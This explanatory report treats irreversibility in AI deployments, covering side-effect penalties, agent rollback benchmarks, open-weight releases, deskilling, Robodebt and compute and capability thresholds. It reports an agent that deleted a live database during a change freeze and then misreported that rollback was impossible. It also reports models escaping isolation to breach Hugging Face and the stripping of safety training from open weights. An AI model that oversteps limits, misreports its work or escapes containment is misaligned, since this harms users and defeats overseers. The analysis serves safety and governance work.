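R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The side-effect measure, d, is the average loss of reachability across states, and gains for some states don't offset losses for others. The agent's reward is its task reward minus β × d, where β sets how much side effects matter. A large enough reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds doesn't outweigh the penalty for smashing a vase.

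A room with two vases, each intact or broken, has four possible states. If both are intact, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks one, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so d, the fraction of states lost, is 2/4 = 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one state, and d = 3/4 = 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

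The choice of baseline mattered just as much. In one test, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because eating it would have been irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues then tried comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. With this second baseline, it sometimes put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed if the agent had done nothing. They settled on a stepwise baseline, which avoided both problems by comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

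Later researchers changed both parts of the measure. Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with a set of goals and penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve them. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) found that the stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm, and recommended returning to a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the goal-based version but allows other kinds of score. It adjusts the strength of the penalty during use to guarantee a limit on how often the agent breaks the rule.

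Relative reachability comes closest to a real measurement of irreversibility, but nobody can calculate it exactly for an office agent. The calculation compares every pair of possible states, which is feasible only in tiny simulated worlds. A company's email and databases have far too many states. The basic version also weights every state equally, although losing a customer's records matters more than losing a temporary file. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning the weights from people, which would make the measure depend on human judgement again.

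### Can an agent recover when something goes wrong?

Even if an action can be undone, the agent has to work out how and do it correctly. Few researchers have tested this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory over long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers. Rollback of outside effects such as payments is rarer still. The survey also notes that two popular benchmarks check whether an agent's action was correct, but not whether anyone could undo a wrong one.

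*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests a related skill. Suppose an agent renews a subscription and the payment system charges $1,200, but the confirmation gets lost and the agent receives only an error. If it tries again, the customer may pay twice.

UndoBench runs each task twice under matching conditions, once normally and once with a fault like this one. It then counts only the pairs in which the agent succeeded in the normal run, to separate failures of recovery from failures of basic skill. In the main study, which used two small open models and 12 kinds of task, agents completed 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs (83.5%). They recovered from the fault in 1,124 of the 2,406 paired runs (46.7%). When the software simply retried, 53% of the runs with faults produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

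Better general ability didn't close the gap. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, two more recent commercial models, together completed about 79% of the normal runs, but with simple retries they recovered in only about 21% of the cases they could otherwise handle.

Recovery also depended heavily on when the fault occurred. On four tasks that could fail partway through, the two commercial models recovered at these rates:

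| When the fault occurred | Simple retry | Check what happened, then retry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before confirmation | 43% | 75% |

Before an agent makes a change, there is nothing to repair, so it can safely retry. Partway through the change, checking helped with only one of the four tasks. In the other three, the agent couldn't see enough of the half-finished change or had no permitted way to repair it.

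The biggest improvement came from changing the service instead of the agent. If each request carries a unique key, the service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. Only some of the 12 tasks originally supported such keys, and the commercial models recovered 33% of the time when they used them. Once every service supported the keys, the figure rose to 97%. Whether an agent's mistake is recoverable may depend more on the company that runs the tool than on the one that built the model. These percentages come from only 12 kinds of task and could differ a good deal elsewhere.

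Despite its name, UndoBench mostly tests whether an agent can finish a task exactly once after a technical failure. It doesn't test whether an agent that has refunded the wrong customer can notice and correct the mistake, which would be more relevant to an oversight rule.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted his live database anyway, according to Fortune (2025). The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

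The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY reproduces his next post: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." He later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's answer.

An agent's account of what it has destroyed comes from the same model that made the mistake, and the model may never have checked the backups. In this case the report was too pessimistic, and if Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover. The opposite error could be worse, because someone might approve a deletion after an agent wrongly reported that a backup existed.

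False reports of permanent loss can also outlast the incident. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes "permanent data loss" to the agent. The monitor marks its summary of the case as AI-generated. A regulator who used such entries to count irreversible incidents would wrongly include this one.

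A successful rollback can still do damage. Replit's documentation, as quoted in The Stack, warns that a rollback also removes later edits, including the user's own, and any database changes made since. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem when they restored an old file.

Other owners have been less lucky. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups recovered only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season from a production server, erasing months of work.

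Replit responded to Lemkin's case by separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and developing a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separation is the most dependable of these, since an agent can't delete a database it can't reach. If an agent needs access to live data, its owner can first restore the latest backup to a separate machine, check that the records are complete and time the restoration. This test gives better evidence of whether lost data can be recovered than a class in a registry or the agent's own answer, but the owner has to repeat it whenever the system changes.

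## Can we measure whether an AI deployment or model release can be undone?

An engineer can test a backup by restoring it on a spare machine, but there is no equivalent test for an AI deployment, because nobody keeps a backup of everything it changes. Switching the system off prevents new harm without reversing the harm already done. By the time the owner wants to withdraw the system, it may have made thousands of decisions about people, and staff may have stopped doing the work themselves.

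### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

In November 2026 OpenAI described how it stops its research models in an emergency. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene, and output also stops if the control system fails. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that work also pauses automatically if a research model reaches the internet.

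The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. A program as fast as Knight Capital's would make more than 50,000 trades in 35 seconds. The 35-second figure also covers research work, not the products the public uses.

Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done. In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges the breach. Stopping the models would end such an intrusion, but the victim would still have to find out what the models had read or changed and replace any exposed passwords.

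For most deployments, noticing a fault sooner matters far more than stopping the system faster. Suppose a benefits office's system makes 2,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong. If the office notices after 90 days, it has 1,800 wrong decisions to correct. Halting the system in 35 seconds instead of a day would spare about 20 people a wrong decision, while noticing the fault 30 days sooner would spare 600. If staff can correct 30 cases a day, correcting them all takes another 60 days, so a claimant wrongly assessed on the first day could wait 150 days for a correction.

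Deployments also differ from single actions because many copies of a system can share one fault. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* models a fleet of agents in which a share g is exposed to a common fault, and prevention has a strength c between 0 and 1. The extra irreversible harm from the fault is proportional to g × (1 − c). In the model, adding agents doesn't average this harm away, and detection comes too late to reduce it. Detection can often do more in real deployments, since a fault may cause harm over several weeks and a prompt halt then protects the people it would have reached later.

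### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can replace a closed model because it runs on the developer's own servers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and three days later OpenAI began restoring the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Downloads probably overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but anyone with one copy can make more.

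As with WizardLM 2, deleting the original files would leave existing copies working, because running the weights on one's own computer requires no connection to the developer. Casper and colleagues accept that deletion can still make a model much harder for new users to get.

Copies also change as they spread. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) counted models on Hugging Face whose safety training someone had deliberately removed. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 of these models, plus 8,164 compressed versions that are easier to run on ordinary computers. Excluding compressed versions, about 89 new models appeared each month until late 2025. The rate rose to about 338 a month after someone published a tool that automates the removal.

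Most of the people who compress and repost these models did not make them, so deleting an original leaves the reposted versions online. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions, so a host could make many of them harder to find by closing a few accounts. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 compressed models, although people who downloaded them presumably still have them.

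These figures describe how widely modified models spread, not how much harm they do. 10a Labs counted repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, found them mainly by keyword and used an AI model to classify them. Of 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models, 10a Labs judged 25% explicitly malicious, while the rest could also serve legitimate purposes.

A safety test before release covers only the version tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that people have removed safety training with a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars' worth of computing. A company that lets customers adjust a closed model can detect the same attack and cut off the customer. Researchers are trying to make open models resist such changes, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can defeat these methods.

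Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, because people can't unlock knowledge a model never learned. Casper and colleagues report that this works better for whole fields of science than for habits such as refusing harmful requests. One attempt with gpt-oss didn't work. Developers also have to filter the data before training, long before they know how people will use the model.

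Developers can also open access gradually. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several options, including access through the developer's servers, permission to fine-tune the model there, and weights that anyone can download. A developer can reverse any step before the download. Tse and colleagues also discuss watermarks in the weights and ways of inferring which model a variant came from. These techniques help investigators trace copies but can't delete them.

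### How long does a closed model's lead last?

An open-weight release changes less if someone else is about to publish an equally capable model. Recent estimates put open models a few months behind the best closed ones:

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, a research organisation | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | Cyber capability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
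| UK government institute, in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) | Cyber capability | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public data | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private data | 8–10 months |

The last two rows may differ because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not. The gap also varies by subject. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss-120b, before its release in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

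These lags also matter for closed models. If a developer withdraws a closed model because it is dangerous, the public will probably have an open model with similar abilities within a year, so withdrawal mainly delays access to those abilities.

For an open-weight release, the lag affects the choice of baseline. If a similar model would have come out four months later anyway, the release brought an irreversible change forward by four months. That is a fair way to estimate one release's effect, but every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the next release, so it could excuse every release. The four months could also be valuable if software companies use them to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

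### When people can't manage without the system

A company can withdraw a closed system and still be unable to work as it did before, because its staff have forgotten how. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

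The drop is worrying, but the study wasn't a randomised trial, and other changes at the clinics may explain part of it. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would recover their skill with practice, which is what matters for reversibility.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical model to try to answer that question. In the model, people learn in proportion to the skill they still have. Suppose practice doubles a person's skill each year. Someone at half their former level would recover in a year, while someone at a thousandth of it would need about ten. In the paper's model, a society that delegates its work to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Doing 20% of tasks without AI would preserve 92% more capability when the AI is highly capable.

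The figure of centuries comes from the model's assumption about learning, which looks wrong for most skills. Medical schools train beginners who have never treated anyone, and they would still have textbooks and recordings if every practising doctor had lost the skill. But researchers could test the model's prediction that people lose skills to AI faster than they regain them.

Skill loss also weakens human oversight, because a person who checks an AI system's work needs to know how to do it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, suggests asking whether the reviewer could still do the job without the AI. An employer can measure this by having reviewers do a sample of cases with the system switched off.

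Difficulty switching suppliers is another form of dependence. Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud-computing customers changed supplier each year. Some may have stayed because they were satisfied, and changing AI models can be much easier than moving a company's data. A better measure for a particular deployment would be how long the organisation takes to move the same work to another supplier's model, and how many more errors result.

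Users may also resist losing a system they like. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, including some who had come to treat the old model as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Withdrawing GPT-4o was always technically easy, but it took OpenAI two attempts over six months.

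### Decisions that compound

The effects of a decision can grow after the system that made it is no longer in use. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, that used simple arithmetic rather than AI to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The program averaged her income over all 26 fortnights of the year, so she appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming, and the government sent her a debt notice.

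The Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Refunds began in July 2020. The government also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 another A$475 million. But some people had borrowed money or fallen behind on rent to pay debts they didn't owe, and a public inquiry heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving notices.

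Each knock-on effect makes restoration harder, because someone has to find it before they can repair it. The government knew how much money it had taken from each person, but it had no list of the people who had lost a flat as a result. Landlords or lenders, for example, may also have relied on the false debt when making later decisions about those people, and refunding the money wouldn't correct those decisions.

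### Could people gradually lose control of their institutions?

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this concern from individuals to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills more of these roles for less money, companies and governments that keep relying on people will lose out to those that don't. As people become less necessary, they lose the bargaining power that made institutions take their interests into account.

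The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to lobby for weaker rules, which would speed up the replacement. Each step might be reversible by itself, since a company can rehire its staff. But even if no AI system seized power, by the time people wanted to reverse all the steps together, they might no longer have the influence to do it.

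One objection is that people could use loyal AI systems to protect themselves. A voter's AI adviser could warn her that her influence was shrinking, and voters could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds while they still had the power to do so. This objection is strong if AI systems reliably do what people want, but a loyal adviser doesn't solve the problem of competition. A country might know it was giving up too much control and still fear falling behind its rivals if it stopped.

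Another reply is that societies have survived such changes before. Most people once worked on farms, and workers gained political influence as farm jobs disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that former farm workers were still needed in factories and offices, while their argument is about AI that can replace people almost everywhere.

Nobody knows how to measure how close a society is to losing control in this way. A fall in wages as a share of national income might be a warning sign, but it could have other causes, and no particular level marks a point of no return. Researchers at Oxford and Theia Finance Labs have proposed "Silicon Boundaries" in nine areas, including mental health and democratic stability. *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (Oxford Sustainable Finance Group, 2026) describes these as thresholds beyond which AI's contribution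 to instability outweighs its benefits. Crossing one is not necessarily irreversible, because people can abandon a technology that does more harm than good if they still have an alternative.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a society's failure to recover by a chosen date doesn't prove that the loss is permanent, and recommends reporting the failure itself. A report can say that a society was "not restored after five years" because that can be measured, but calling the loss "permanent" is a forecast.

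### Duseja's threshold

*Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) proposes a threshold for when regulators should stop relying on remedies after the event. It calls a harm "effectively irreversible" if nobody can feasibly restore the affected system to functional equivalence within a period that matters for governance. The proposal mainly concerns synthetic misinformation, AI-generated defamation and job losses from automation.

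An assessor codes each harm on three variables:

- non-restorability, or whether intervention can bring back something that works as well as before,
- relational depth, or whether the harm changes trust, credibility or people's standing across many decisions, and
- distributional diffusion, or whether the harm spreads faster than a central authority can correct it.

A harm has to meet all three conditions to cross the threshold, which Duseja calls the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. The result determines which kind of rule applies:

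| Type of harm | Response |
| --- | --- |
| A product causes harm that someone can repair | Ordinary product rules and remedies |
| A product causes irreversible harm that stays local | Strict liability, so the victim need not prove negligence |
| A product causes harm that meets all three conditions | Precautions in the design of the system |
| A product works as intended and displaces workers | Economic policy, such as retraining |

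The precautions include human oversight that leaves a record, uncertainty limits above which a system must refer a decision to a person, warnings or delays that slow users down, and labels that show where content came from.

The harm from a false accusation in one private report might be local, while a fabricated video that millions of people share could cross the threshold. Treating the two cases differently makes sense, because a court can order a correction to the report but can't reach everyone who believed the video.

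Requiring all three conditions creates a gap, though. Suppose criminals use an open-weight model to make a poison that kills 500 people in one city. The deaths are irreversible, but the harm doesn't spread through a network and may not change anyone's credibility. Read literally, the threshold leaves this case to strict liability, which would probably come too late and might not reach the developer. The threshold suits harms to trust and reputation better than physical disasters.

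Duseja bases the proposal on existing research and a comparison of regulatory frameworks. That is a reasonable way to design a rule, but it doesn't show that two assessors would code a harm the same way. When a reviewer rated the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry, a much simpler task, only half of the ratings matched. Researchers would also have to test whether assessors can predict the three variables before a deployment, and whether the four precautions reduce the harm.

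### A recovery profile

A more practical approach is to measure four things separately: how much of the earlier state someone can restore, how long that takes, what it costs and who can do it. A definition of irreversibility has to specify all four. A recovery profile could record them, along with the delay before anyone detects the problem.

The affected person's wait is the detection delay plus the time needed to stop the system and repair the damage. In the benefits office example, detection took 90 days, stopping the system took 35 seconds and repairing the damage took up to 60 days.

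The profile needs a separate line for each thing that people might lose. Canada's questionnaire has one question about reversibility, so a department can consider only the money and answer "reversible" even if some claimants lose their homes. Averaging the losses into one score would hide the same problem.

The table applies the profile to a benefits-eligibility system, a hospital triage tool that ranks patients by urgency, and an open-weight release. The data for the benefits system come from Robodebt. Some of the data for the triage tool come from Wong and colleagues (2021), who tested a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on records from a Michigan hospital. The sepsis tool missed 67% of the patients who developed the condition.

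| | Benefits-eligibility system | Hospital triage tool | Open-weight release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share restored | Money: most or all (data). Lost homes and health: little (judgement) | Manual triage: nearly all (judgement). Deaths: none (data) | Developer's sole control of the weights: none (judgement) |
| Time | Refunds began up to five years after the first notices (data) | Hours to return to manual triage (judgement) | No foreseeable end (judgement) |
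| Cost | About A$751 million in refunds (data) | Extra staff hours (judgement until a hospital counts them) | No known sum is enough (judgement) |
| Who can act | The government agency (data) | The hospital, for its procedures (data) | Hosts can remove public copies (data); nobody can reach all private ones (judgement) |
| Delay before detection | About four years until the government stopped the scheme (data) | 20 months from the last patient records to publication (data) | Unknown for misuse (judgement); copying can start within hours (data) |

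Robodebt also shows that "detection" needs a careful definition. Government lawyers doubted the scheme's legality in 2014, before it began, and a tribunal member ruled against it in 2017. The scheme took so long to stop mostly because people who could have stopped it didn't act on what others had found. A profile should therefore record both when someone first raised the problem and when someone with authority stopped the system.

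An assessment of the triage tool needs separate lines for the hospital's procedures and its patients. The hospital can probably return to manual triage the same day if its nurses have stayed in practice. But if the tool ranked a patient with sepsis too low and she died, returning to manual triage would protect only later patients. A faulty tool is also hard to detect quickly. Some patients with sepsis die even with good care, so a single death is rarely enough to show that the tool is at fault.

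Several of the open-weight entries are judgements because nobody has shown that a complete recall is possible or could prove that one had succeeded. They are still fairly safe. The profile doesn't measure what people will do with the copies, which is uncertain.

Even the entries marked as data come from earlier cases. They are good evidence of what can go wrong, but a new benefits system may keep better records than Robodebt did, and a new triage tool may be more accurate. An assessor should replace these entries with measurements from the system being assessed as soon as possible.

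### What a drill can and can't test

An organisation can measure some of these entries before launch by holding a rollback drill. A benefits office could plant 50 wrong decisions in a test copy of its records, without telling the staff who check them, and time how long the staff take to notice the errors, stop the system and restore each claimant's correct payment. A hospital could run a shift with the triage tool switched off, with extra staff on hand to protect patients, and compare waiting times and errors with those of a normal shift.

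A successful drill doesn't prove that recovery will always work. If staff corrected all 50 planted errors, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, because whoever plants them has to think of them first. A drill in the first month tests people who still remember the old way of working, so an organisation would have to repeat the drill every year or so to find out whether staff had lost those skills.

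A developer can rehearse much less of an open-weight release. It can retrain the model as an attacker might, check whether a watermark survives changes to the weights, and practise withdrawing the model while access still runs through its own servers. But it can't rehearse a recall after publication, because giving the public real weights as a test would already be a release.

Drills also can't reveal harm that takes years to build up. A school could switch off its AI tutors for a week to see whether teachers coped, but that wouldn't show how ten years of using the tutors would affect what pupils can do. Comparing schools that adopted the tutors at different times would give better evidence, as long as some schools hadn't adopted them yet.

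## How does irreversibility compare with compute and capability as a trigger?

A developer can estimate in a minute, before training starts, how much computation a new model will take, whereas an organisation may need months of drills to find out how well it could recover from an AI deployment. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written compute triggers into their rules for frontier models in large part because compute is easy to estimate. The leading companies' own policies rely mainly on capability, which is more closely related to the danger but much harder to measure.

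### Compute triggers in law

| Law | Compute line | Revenue condition | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year for most duties | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | As in California | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | As in California | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

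Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with enough revenue must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). It still gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois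 is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditors will check whether a developer followed its procedures, but they won't assess whether its models are safe.

There is no federal equivalent. An executive order of October 2023 made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government has since opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed in September 2026, is voluntary.

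### What compute can and can't show

A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training, and an auditor can check the compute total against records of how many chips the developer used and for how long.

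Two papers from 2024 set out the main arguments for and against compute triggers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler argued that compute is the best available first filter because it is easy to measure and tends to rise with capability. They didn't think it should be used to decide which safeguards a model needs. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, since small models often outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier.

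Efficiency gains support Hooker's argument. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model using 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, about 27 months later, and using less than the threshold soon afterwards.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. SB 53 counts any further training, such as fine-tuning, but no law counts the computation a model uses to answer a question. A user can get much better results from the same number of training FLOP by letting a model work for longer or running many copies of it.

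Distillation (training a small model on a larger one's answers) is another way to get more capability from less compute. Lawmakers can write rules that cover it. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. Such a rule is harder to enforce when one company secretly distils another's model.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year, as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, with 45 to 148 of them above 10²⁶. It also considers a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, which would add a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But that threshold would rise with each larger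 training run, and a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when another company trains a bigger one.

### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that falls somewhere between compute and capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

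perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If the model always assigned that token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, and a better model would score lower. A more efficient training method can lower a model's perplexity without using more compute, so a perplexity limit would close one of the gaps Hooker worried about.

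Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing perplexity figures but points out that scores depend on how a model splits text into tokens, which makes companies hard to compare. Perplexity also reflects only the first phase of training. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and from models that reason before answering, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed it.

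### How companies word a capability trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model reaches High for biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables someone with basic technical training to create a known threat. The comparison is with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the baseline in the past is sensible, because a developer can't then argue that its model adds no danger beyond what rivals already sell. (Another clause weakens this by letting OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones.)

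OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development, and it commits to halting development until it has specified them.

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions. Anthropic must see or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speed-up, rather than something else such as extra chips.

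Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It runs early-warning tests that trigger an alert below the threshold, so that staff have time to respond before a model reaches it. The September 2025 version of its framework requires a safety review before the company releases a model that has reached a relevant level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires a review for large-scale use inside the company.

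Tests can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, since someone may later find a better way to elicit it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the EU and California laws, therefore treats a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This resembles treating an unrecognised agent action as irreversible until someone shows that it isn't.

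### Astra's 27 days

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model then scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws along the way. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser, and it built a complete attack that took control of the underlying computer. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

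Two days later OpenAI released Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the company's most capable broadly deployed model. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in the meantime and restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In tests with prompts designed to get round its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for the previous model. At that rate, about 85 of every 1,000 such requests would get past the model, although other safeguards might stop them.

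The case is good evidence that a capability trigger can delay a valuable product. But OpenAI alone decided that Astra had crossed the threshold, that the safeguards were sufficient and that the delay could end. It also continued some smaller-scale training under stricter controls. The company has called for stronger public institutions to test models before release (OpenAI), which would give outsiders a say in such decisions.

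OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the monitored models use to produce their output. The company had also paused some training for two weeks, largely because of the break-in at Hugging Face the month before. Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, and OpenAI had never rated an earlier model Critical. The models involved were therefore below the threshold at which OpenAI requires its strictest controls on development.

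### Capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model has a time horizon of five hours if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours. In March 2026, METR's tests were nearly too easy for the best models. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A legal threshold of 24 hours would have been useless for this model because nobody could tell whether the model exceeded it.

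METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The paper's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Longer tasks take longer to write and to try out on people, and many important ones have no answer that a program can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). A model can therefore be above a threshold on one kind of task and far below it on another.

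Outside analysts have found that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the calculation treats uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that size would shift the estimated date on which models cross a threshold by a little over four months.

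Tenfold increases in an AI system's time horizon aren't all equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A regulator who assumed each tenfold increase added the same danger would probably set the early thresholds too close together.

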